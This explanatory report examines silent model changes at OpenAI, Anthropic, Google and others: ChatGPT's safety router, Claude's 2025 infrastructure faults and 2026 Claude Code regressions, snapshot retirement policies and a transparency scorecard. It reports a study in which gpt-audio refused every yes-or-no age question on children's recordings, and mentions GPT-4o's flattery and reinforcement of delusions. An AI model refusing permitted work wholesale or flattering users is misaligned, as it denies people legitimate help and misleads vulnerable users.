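When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the name disappeared from ChatGPT's menu, so users could see it was gone. A company can also change what users get without changing the name on the screen. OpenAI did this deliberately in September 2025, when ChatGPT began sending some emotional messages to a different model from the one the user had selected. Anthropic did it mostly by accident, when server faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 and changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, had a similar effect in spring 2026.

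### What OpenAI announced and what users found

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI published its safety plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It wrote that ChatGPT's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, "regardless of which model a person first selected".

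OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models spend more time on the context before they answer. In its tests, these models also followed safety guidelines more consistently, and users found it harder to persuade them to break the guidelines.

The post gave no starting date. On 27 September, users discovered that ChatGPT was sending some of their messages to an undocumented model named "gpt-5-chat-safety". That weekend, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed for such conversations.

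The Decoder described the original plan as a safeguard for acute distress, and saw this as an extension of it. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had written "some sensitive conversations" and gave acute distress only as an example. But someone who read the post on 2 September would probably have expected the router to activate during a crisis, not when they mentioned a dead pet. The post also hadn't mentioned a special safety model.

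### How a message reaches a different model

OpenAI has said only that the router uses the context of the conversation. In a typical system of this kind, a classifier reads each new message and some of the earlier conversation, then estimates how likely the new message is to be sensitive. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software sends the conversation to the safer model, whose reply appears in the same window. The heise online article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

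Turley said that ChatGPT decided this separately for each message and that any switch was temporary. Two models could therefore take turns replying in one conversation. A user might tell GPT-4o about a bad day, get an answer from the safety model, then ask for a recipe and get it from GPT-4o, which would be continuing from a reply it hadn't written.

Turley also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", but people had to suspect a switch before they would ask. The cautious router might also treat "Which model is this?" as a new, unemotional message and send it back to the usual model. Unless ChatGPT checks which model wrote the previous reply, it could correctly name the model now active and still mislead the user.

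Some people did see a label. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user says replies were marked "GPT-5 used" after they chose GPT-4o, and that the change altered the tone of emotional and creative conversations. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had substituted the model or mislabelled the replies.

### The safety argument for overriding a user's choice

People often choose a model for reasons unrelated to a crisis. Someone may pick GPT-4o because it writes good birthday poems and, two months later, tell it that they want to die. They are in no state to compare models at that point. In Keeman and Keeman's test, GPT-4o was the weakest of three models at noticing danger. A company that knows this and leaves the conversation with GPT-4o has also made a decision about the user's safety.

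Routing also takes less away from users than retiring a model does, because they keep the model they like for messages that aren't rerouted. It may have made it easier for OpenAI to keep offering GPT-4o while the company faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

The main argument for forced security patches is that unpatched computers endanger other people's. Safety routing mainly protects the user, by overriding a choice the user has made. That is easiest to defend when the danger is grave and the user's judgement is impaired, as in a suicidal crisis. Neither is usually true of a conversation about a divorce, so the case for routing depends heavily on how accurately the router distinguishes the two.

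That is difficult because few messages come from people in crisis. Suppose one message in a thousand comes from someone in real danger, and a good classifier catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. With these invented numbers, it would correctly switch 950 messages out of a million and wrongly switch 19,980, so about 95 per cent of the switches would be mistakes. OpenAI could reduce the mistakes by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more people in danger.

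Some evidence suggests that the router redirected ordinary messages. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025) reports one user's tests on 28 September, in which the router sent harmless but warmly worded messages to gpt-5-chat-safety. One person's tests from a single day are too limited to establish how often this happened, but they show that the router also affected people who had selected GPT-5, not only those who had insisted on keeping GPT-4o.

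For most people, a mistaken switch means one stiff reply. It matters more to someone who writes fiction about grief, or who uses ChatGPT to talk through their feelings and gets a different voice whenever they do. Such a user may learn to leave feelings out to keep the model they like, which would give the router fewer warning signs to detect.

Paying customers also objected on principle. They had only just got GPT-4o back after the #keep4o protest, and now ChatGPT could override their choice of model without telling them. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". According to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, many experts and users welcomed the safety features, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

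OpenAI later reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its wider work on distress, done with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, had led to a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. That is a large improvement by OpenAI's own standard, but it came from retraining ChatGPT's default model and doesn't measure whether people were better off when the router moved them to another model.

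On balance, OpenAI has a strong case for switching models when someone seems to be in danger, but a weak one for switching whenever a conversation becomes emotional. Neither is a reason to hide the switch. If OpenAI worries that a notice about distress would embarrass or alarm a vulnerable person, it could instead put a small label with the model's name under the reply.

### How the routing has changed since

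On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognise distress, and that the model now handled conversations with distressed users as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. ChatGPT would therefore send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or any non-reasoning model. A month earlier, OpenAI had argued for moving such conversations to reasoning models.

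The update also suggests that the conflict can be avoided if a model can handle a crisis itself, because users who chose it then don't need to be switched to another. This is harder with an old model such as GPT-4o, because retraining it might change the manner that people wanted to keep. GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 ended the most bitter version of the dispute.

OpenAI has since given paying customers more control over model switches meant to improve an answer. Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces a note from March, when automatic switching from Instant to Thinking became a setting. OpenAI ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro in September 2026, except for safety.

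The safety system now also uses information from earlier conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. This is sensible, because a question that looks innocent on its own may be worrying given what the person wrote the day before. But it means that two people who select the same model can get different answers to the same question because of these notes.

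Switches may also be getting harder to notice. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the tone of quick and slower answers more similar, so that moving between them would feel like waiting for a fuller reply. This makes ChatGPT more pleasant to use, but it also removes the abrupt change of voice that had alerted people to the router.

OpenAI has been more open about requests involving computer security or biology, though not at first. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that automated monitors for suspicious activity might affect developers doing legitimate security work. A week later, a subscriber to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed that it had suddenly slowed down and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), the subscriber posted a log showing that GPT-5.2 had answered instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. Another developer blamed a fault that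 had wrongly flagged some users.

By the middle of the year OpenAI was handling these requests differently. If a request needs an extra safety check, Codex displays a message saying so and may offer to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. The user decides whether to switch, and OpenAI promises that Codex "will not silently switch models" through this control. The checks are still a nuisance, because after a run of suspicious-looking requests they can apply for a while to everything the user asks. But the user knows what is happening and can complain to OpenAI if it seems wrong.

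So someone who asks about a computer virus can get a clearer notice than someone who writes about a bereavement. The risk of embarrassing someone explains part of this difference, but not why OpenAI chose to name the replacement model only when asked.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users of Claude complained that its answers had become worse. Many suspected Anthropic of saving money by quietly giving them an inferior model. The company's engineering account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), denies this and attributes the problems to three faults that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on processors from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and two of the faults affected only Google's, known as TPUs.

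The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up some servers for a planned version of Claude Sonnet 4 that could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests went to those servers and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

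About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Even a low error rate can affect a large share of users when they send many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 100 would have a 55 per cent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). But the errors were clustered, because after one request went to the wrong server, that user's next messages tended to go there too. One user could therefore get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague had no problems.

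The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its TPU servers. Claude writes by repeatedly estimating the probability of each possible next token and picking one. The misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain an obvious error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

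The third fault was in the step where the software picks the token. Comparing every candidate exactly takes time because Anthropic divides a model among dozens of chips, so the software used a shortcut that found the most likely candidates approximately. The shortcut should have made mistakes only among unlikely candidates, but a bug in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips, sometimes made it drop the most likely one. For example, if Claude is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 97 per cent, but the shortcut drops "Paris", the software has to choose a much less likely token.

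Anthropic had unknowingly hidden this bug with a workaround it added in December 2024. The workaround was for a related problem, in which parts of the system calculated with different precision and got different results for which token was most likely. In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, which exposed the deeper fault. The bug affected Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic has since gone back to the exact comparison, which is slightly less efficient.

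McAllister gives the shares of requests affected only for the first fault, so we can't say how many answers the other two degraded. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had already reported a separate fault that summer, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

### Why the tests missed them and complaints did not

Anthropic's usual tests didn't show the decline that users were describing. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as a bad token or two, so it can still reach the right answer in a benchmark. Anthropic also wasn't continuously running quality tests on the servers that answered customers, where requests were being misrouted. The third fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as how many requests a chip was handling together or whether an engineer had switched on a debugging tool, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on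 the next.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't look at the failures people described. Most users would presumably want to keep that protection even if it meant slower repairs.

Users' reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms in different places. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a server change it had made that day. It still had to rely on such reports to find the faults. On its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it "identify and isolate these bugs".

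Some outsiders thought Anthropic should have caught more itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code). Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered whether running Claude on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble it caused customers. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

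Anthropic opened a public incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first fault began. It described two of the faults on 9 September and published the full account on 17 September. Once it understood the faults, it disclosed them fairly quickly and in unusual detail. The longer delay came earlier, when users had noticed something wrong but the company's own measurements gave it little reason to believe them.

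### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Six months later, users of Claude Code, a tool for writing and editing software, began complaining again. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product, which also affected its office assistant, Claude Cowork, and a kit for developers who build their own agents.

| What Anthropic changed | In force (2026) | What users experienced |
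|---|---|---|
| It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers, but Claude seemed less intelligent |
| It deleted Claude's older reasoning when a session had been idle for an hour; a bug then repeated the deletion at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and used tools oddly |
| It added an instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Slightly worse code |

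Anthropic changed the reasoning effort deliberately. On the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort would make Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company explained the change in a message inside the program, and users could return to high effort by typing a command.

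This was the best-handled change of the three, and the only one that comes close to satisfying all four conditions for consent, but people still complained. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, as people generally do with defaults. It then restored high effort for everyone because users said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and turn it down for simple tasks. A company that wants to trade quality for speed could ask people to opt in, and would learn from how many did whether users liked the trade.

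Anthropic intended the second change to save users money. When someone returned to a session after an hour, Claude had to process the whole conversation again, and deleting its old reasoning made that cheaper. But a bug repeated the deletion with each new request instead of doing it only once, so Claude went on editing files with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic believes the bug also made people use up their usage allowance faster, because the software could no longer reuse earlier work.

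This bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers, who took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

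The third change was to the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between uses of a tool and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, and one showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the instruction.

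After the faults of 2025, Anthropic had promised better tests of the systems that serve Claude. Those tests might not have caught these problems, which arose in the software around the model. But the company again received complaints for weeks that its own measurements didn't confirm. It started investigating in early March and published its explanation on 23 April. Fortune (2026) reports that several customers said they had cancelled, and that users felt "gaslit" by how Anthropic had responded. Some still didn't trust the explanation.

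Anthropic's wording may have contributed to the distrust. In 2025 it wrote that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. The second claim is consistent with everything in Anthropic's account if "models" means the trained networks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the changes did not affect the model's weights or the developer interface. But in March Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly less intelligent answers from Claude Code in return for speed. Its customers pay for the answers, and few would care whether the weights or a setting made them worse.

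### What the name on the screen leaves out

A ChatGPT user who had selected GPT-4o could get a reply from gpt-5-chat-safety, so the name on the screen was wrong for that message. With Claude, the name was correct but a poor guide to quality. In spring 2026, a subscriber who chose Opus 4.6 in Claude Code got worse results than a developer who requested the same model directly. In August 2025, the quality of Sonnet 4 depended partly on where people had bought it. At its worst, a routing fault affected 16 per cent of requests overall, but only 0.18 per cent of those made through Amazon's cloud service and almost none of those made through Google's.

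An accurate label would have settled the first problem. It could appear under each reply, showing which model wrote it and, on request, the reason for any switch. The reason matters because companies also change models to save money. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' difficult questions to its reasoning models, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described this as a cost-cutting measure. A user who sees only that a different model answered can't tell whether the company switched models for safety or to save money.

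OpenAI could also have asked for agreement beforehand. When a person first selects an older model, ChatGPT could explain that a different model will answer if they seem to be in danger, and that the reply will show that model's name. The person would be giving general consent in advance, but to something specific enough to understand. Such a notice would have been harder to write for "sensitive and emotional topics", which suggests that the category was too broad.

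None of this works for an accident. Anthropic couldn't have warned users on 4 August 2025 that it would misroute their requests the next day, and the label "Claude Sonnet 4" would have been accurate throughout. Users can reasonably accept that a complicated service will sometimes fail, but the company should tell them as soon as it has good reason to suspect a problem, even if it can't yet explain it. A short notice on 30 August 2025 that complaints had risen and that Anthropic was investigating would have let people check their work more carefully over the worst weekend. Some notices would be false alarms, since complaints also rise when nothing is wrong, but these would do users little harm.

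Detailed version information would also help. Claude Code has numbered releases, so Anthropic could tell users which one fixed the forgetful sessions. Users saw no such number when the company changed its servers. If it published the dates of server changes, users and outside testers could compare them with the day their results got worse.

It is hard to decide what users should get back, because a month of slightly worse code is hard to price. On 23 April 2026 Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers. This helped people whose allowance had drained too fast, but was worth little to those whose limits were about to renew and nothing to those who had already cancelled. In 2025 some subscribers had complained that they got no credit at all.

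Notifying affected users may be a more useful remedy than money, however. Anthropic calculated that about 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server, so it presumably had records of which requests those were and could have used them to identify and tell those users. A programmer who had accepted Claude's changes to a payment system on 31 August would have had good reason to reread that code.

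## Fixed model versions for developers

People who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps mostly get whatever version the company is running that day. Developers can usually pick a fixed version and keep it for a year or more. So AI companies already sell something close to a right to refuse updates, mainly to developers.

### Asking for a model by name

A developer who wants GPT-5 can request the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07" or the alias "gpt-5", which OpenAI can later point at a newer version. An alias suits a hobbyist who wants improvements without changing code, while an insurer that has checked a model's answers on 500 old claims can use a snapshot to avoid rechecking them next month.

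A snapshot fixes only the model's weights, so answers can still vary. Providers are also withdrawing a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. Developers who wanted repeatable answers used to set it to zero. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, recent Claude models reject any value except the default, and the October 2026 version of the company's developer interface no longer accepts the setting. Google deprecated the setting in July.

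Google is more cautious about what a fixed name means, telling developers that its stable models "usually don't change". Its "latest" aliases switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. In January 2026 Google pointed "gemini-pro-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. It shut that preview down in March, 11 days after announcing the shutdown date, and redirected the preview's own name to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

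In May 2026, Google listed "gemini-2.5-pro" on its cloud service for businesses both as a stable version and as an alias that would automatically move to the next stable version. A developer couldn't tell from the name whether the model would stay fixed or change.

### What happens when a version retires

| Company | Notice it promises | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
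| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google | 2 weeks for previews; it sets a date for a stable model once the next one is out | Some fail, and Google sends others to a newer model |

When OpenAI announces that it is retiring a model, it emails the customers using it, but it reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic also emails developers, and for each active model it gives a date before which it does not expect to retire the model, usually about a year after release.

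Anthropic now gives developers less notice before it retires a model. It gave them about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3, whose retirements it announced in the first half of 2025, but has given about two months for every retirement announced since December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 will get exactly the 60-day minimum, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. A small company could easily spend that long testing a replacement.

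Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest case of a fixed model name being redirected to a different model. Google made the model generally available on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to last until the end of December. On 8 October it deprecated the model and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash that day, and its changelog contains no earlier warning of either change. Developers who had requested a particular stable model got a different one unless they changed their code.

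Redirecting requests from a retired model to a newer one keeps products working even if their owners missed the email about the change. But a redirected program runs on a model that nobody has tested for the job, and this is harder to notice than a failure. A shop's chatbot is probably better off with the newer model, but failing is safer for a program that sorts patients by urgency, because someone will notice and fix it. The provider can't know which kind of program it is dealing with, so it would do better to let the developer choose in advance.

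Developers can also lose access to a model before its published shutdown date. In July 2026, developers reported in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date* that requests to the model were failing, three months before the date they had planned for. One said their application was completely offline. Google wrote in September that it had not deprecated the 2.5 models, so the July failures may have been a fault.

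### When GPT-4o leaves developer access

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left developers' access unchanged. It has kept other models available to developers for longer too.

| Model | Left ChatGPT | Due to leave the standard API | Notice to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
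| GPT-5.1 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months |
| o3 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |

The January shutdown date for GPT-4o applies to its last two remaining versions, from August and November 2024. OpenAI announced the date on 14 October 2026, giving half the notice it promises for a generally available model. It gives no reason for the short notice, such as a safety or legal concern. A developer on OpenAI's community forum titled a thread about the shutdown "without required notice". Some customers may be able to keep a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

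Neither of these versions is the GPT-4o that people were protesting about. In March 2025 OpenAI gave developers the version then in ChatGPT under the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest", and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated model. Wu found that OpenAI never published a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the alias was removed on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. A subscriber who then opened a developer account to get the old model back could find only versions from 2024.

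Developers can be attached to a model's manner as well. In other threads on the forum, they ask OpenAI to keep two speech models because "familiar voices matter", and worry that losing an image model will spoil the look of a game. A dated snapshot only postpones this problem.

### Compared with deferring a Windows update

An administrator of managed Windows computers can delay a feature update for up to 365 days. A developer using a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, often gets a similar period of stability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was available for 14 months, and GPT-5 will have been available to developers for 16. Administrators and developers can both test a new version on a few machines or requests before moving everyone to it.

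Businesses that defer new Windows features have an advantage over developers who use a fixed model version, because they still get security fixes. Changing a snapshot's weights makes it a different model, so a developer who wants a flaw corrected usually has to accept the successor and its other changes. The provider can only add safeguards around the old model.

The end of support is also less disruptive on Windows, because the computer still works afterwards, whereas a retired snapshot can no longer be used. Developers get support for a far shorter time than the LTSC edition's maximum of ten years, although some could download an open-weight model and run it themselves.

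Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has given customers less time to move off old AI models than off old versions of Windows. The tracking service *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* lists automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Azure from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before their retirement. OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to its own developers at the time, so a company's access depended partly on whether it had bought from Microsoft or OpenAI.

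### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall compared how well nine providers let outsiders follow changes to their models. The Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics including version names, release notes, model retirement and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

| What the provider offers | Providers |
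|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Figures from its safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the model served is the one it tested | 0 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The last row has only seven providers because Cohere and AI21 have no comparable consumer chatbot. A label such as "GPT-5" didn't count, since it names a family of models rather than a specific version.

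A company can publish test results for a model without identifying which version it tested, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Its forty-page safety document gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the document doesn't connect that snapshot with either name. A hospital that bought access after reading the results couldn't be sure they described the model it was getting.

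Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it tested is the one customers use. It says it tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to trust that the model answering them is the one Anthropic named.

Some companies that host other people's models do better. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a long code calculated from its files, and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that exact identification is practical. The hash lets a developer request exactly the same files again. But the developer still has to trust Replicate to run them, whereas someone with Windows on their own disk can check the files directly.

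Outsiders could also test the models, but six of the nine providers have terms that ban benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. Cohere, which earned the largest share of the points available to it, has one of the most explicit bans.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. That uncertainty could matter for the most striking result, the zero for confirming which model is being served. The criterion is whether an outsider can connect the deployed model to a published safety evaluation, and a more generous rater might have answered yes for Claude Opus 4.7. The zero depends on a stricter reading, which requires that the outsider can verify the match without relying on the provider's word.

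The scorecard also measures only what companies disclose. A provider that constantly changes its models but documents every change would score better than one that rarely changes them but writes little about it. The results are better evidence of what customers can find out than of how stable the models are.

### Ten releases under one name

DeepSeek put out ten model releases under the name "deepseek-chat", about two months apart on average. It kept the name so that existing programs would keep working. Those programs still received answers, but the model producing them changed with each release.

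DeepSeek named and dated these releases, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. A developer who read the notes could retest their program each time. But the notes didn't keep the old release available, and a developer who had measured the program's error rate would have needed to measure it again with each release. DeepSeek published V2.5, one of the versions behind the name, as an open model, so a developer with enough hardware could have kept using that version.

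### A replacement that never gave an age

Even with good notice, a developer may find that a measurement made on one model is useless for the next. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, tested whether AI models could tell from a recording that a speaker was a child. A company might use such a check to decide whether a user gets the version of a product meant for adults.

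OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview, one of the models in a study, while the researchers were still collecting data. The researchers switched to its successor, gpt-audio, and could compare the two on the same short recordings of 28 children aged 5 to 10 reading from a script.

| Question about the recording | GPT-4o Audio Preview | gpt-audio |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker over 13? | Refused 94.0% of the time | Refused every time |
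| Is the speaker over 18? | Refused 96.4% of the time | Refused every time |
| How old is the speaker? | Refused 81.0% of the time | Refused 65.5% of the time and otherwise gave no age |

When gpt-audio did not refuse the last question, its response was an offer to help and a request for the recording, which the researchers had already sent. It refused each of the two yes-or-no questions all 924 times, across all the recordings they tried, including spontaneous speech and clips with background noise.

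The old model had already refused most questions about the scripted clips, so the check hardly worked on them even before the replacement. The old model did much better on half-minute classroom recordings of other children, where it answered almost every question and wrongly put the child over 13 in only 2.5 per cent of its answers. A company relying on that figure would have had no reason to expect a successor that refused to answer. But nobody ran gpt-audio on the classroom recordings, so we don't know how it would have done there.

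Stewart and colleagues also can't rule out that a technical fault stopped the recordings from reaching gpt-audio. The result would be much the same for a company using the check. The replies arrived in the normal format without an error code, so ordinary monitoring would not have flagged them. If the product treated a refusal as a sign that the user was a child, it would apply its child protections to every child and to every adult whose recording the model refused to judge. If it treated a refusal as permission to continue, every child would get past the check.

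OpenAI gave developers plenty of notice before removing the old model, although the researchers warn that a provider can replace a model without any. It announced the removal in September 2025 and carried it out on 7 May 2026. It had also labelled the model a preview, and it advises companies not to depend on previews. OpenAI now recommends gpt-audio-1.5 as the replacement, which the researchers did not test, and plans to remove gpt-audio on 20 January 2027. A company that built its age check on the old model and then switched to gpt-audio, as the researchers did, would therefore have to validate a new model twice in less than a year.

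Another fault in the study came from software the researchers had installed themselves. An old version of Google's code library garbled the recordings before sending them to a Gemini model. The model gave no warning and confidently described young children as adults with deep voices. For one 7-year-old, it estimated an age of 48 with the old library and 7 with a newer one. A snapshot of the model would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the library.

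### Why subscribers get less

Developers have a stronger practical need for fixed versions. Their programs may depend on answers having a particular format, so an unexpected change can break a product for thousands of people who have never heard of the model it uses. Advance notice also helps developers, because they can run the same requests through the old and new models and compare the results. Most ChatGPT subscribers don't have a set of test requests, though a translator with carefully adjusted prompts comes close.

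Cost explains some of the difference in how long old models last. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Developers generally pay for what they use, so a model with a few heavy users can still cover its costs, whereas subscribers pay a flat fee however much the model costs to run. But a provider could limit how much subscribers use an old version before removing it.

To save capacity, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models in September 2026 to developers who had actively used them before, and said it would keep serving the models until further notice. Luka did something similar for long-standing Replika users, and other chat apps could too.

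The safety argument for removing a model is stronger for a chat app, which people in distress use directly. VentureBeat reports the argument that GPT-4o's training made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and that the campaign to save it was itself a sign of the problem. But OpenAI will have sold GPT-4o to developers for eleven months after removing it from ChatGPT, and a developer can build a companion app for the same vulnerable people. If OpenAI thought the model was too dangerous for these people, it would also have had to restrict what developers did with it. Developers had older versions, which may have been less prone to flattery, though OpenAI hasn't given that as a reason for keeping them available longer.

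Simplicity is a good reason not to show everyone a menu of twelve models. eWeek points out that each extra model also adds work for the people who test it, monitor it and answer customers' questions. Most of that work is unavoidable while the model remains in the app, but the company can still avoid cluttering the menu. Before OpenAI removed o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it kept them in a settings page for paying customers, where only people who wanted them had to see them.

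There are decent reasons for keeping fewer old models in a chat app and retiring them sooner, but they don't explain why subscribers can't find out which dated version they are using. Adding the date to a label under each reply would require no extra processors and expose nobody to a dangerous model. A provider trying out several versions at once couldn't name a single one for all its users, but it could still label each reply, because its software has to send each message to a specific version.

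## Measuring how a model has changed

A dated version name under each reply would show ChatGPT's users that the model had changed, but not how its answers had changed. In April 2025, OpenAI couldn't have told users that its answers had become more flattering, because it had no test for flattery. Even a company that tests thoroughly can only roughly describe how a model has changed.

### A list of features and a spread of answers

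When Microsoft stopped people from setting up picture passwords, it could describe the change in one sentence, and anyone could check the settings to see whether the option was still there.

A model's behaviour is harder to list. For any prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the software picks one partly at random. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a steady job to open a café. The old version might encourage them in 30 per cent of its replies and the new one in 60 per cent. Both versions can produce either answer, so a person who asks once learns almost nothing about the change.

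*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formally defines when two versions of a model behave identically. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the old version answers prompt x with y, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the new version. The two versions behave identically on a set of prompts only if P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the set and every answer y.

Nobody can check that directly. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, chooses from 128,256 tokens at each step, so an answer of 250 tokens, roughly a long paragraph, has about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to list. People can also write any prompt they like.

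A company has to use samples to measure how a model has changed. It sends some prompts to the old and new versions, scores the answers and reports an average, or its staff read a few dozen replies and write down their impressions. A release note about behaviour summarises those samples, so it depends on which prompts people chose and what they looked for. A note that the new version "refuses less often" could be true on average but false for a nurse who asks about overdoses.

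### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known attempt to measure a change in a model shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, which OpenAI then offered to developers at the same time. In the first version of the study, they asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent for the March snapshot to 2.4 per cent for the June one.

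The result spread quickly, sometimes inaccurately. Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, wrongly told Fortune's readers that the percentages came from repeatedly asking about one number, 17077, which the study used only as an example.

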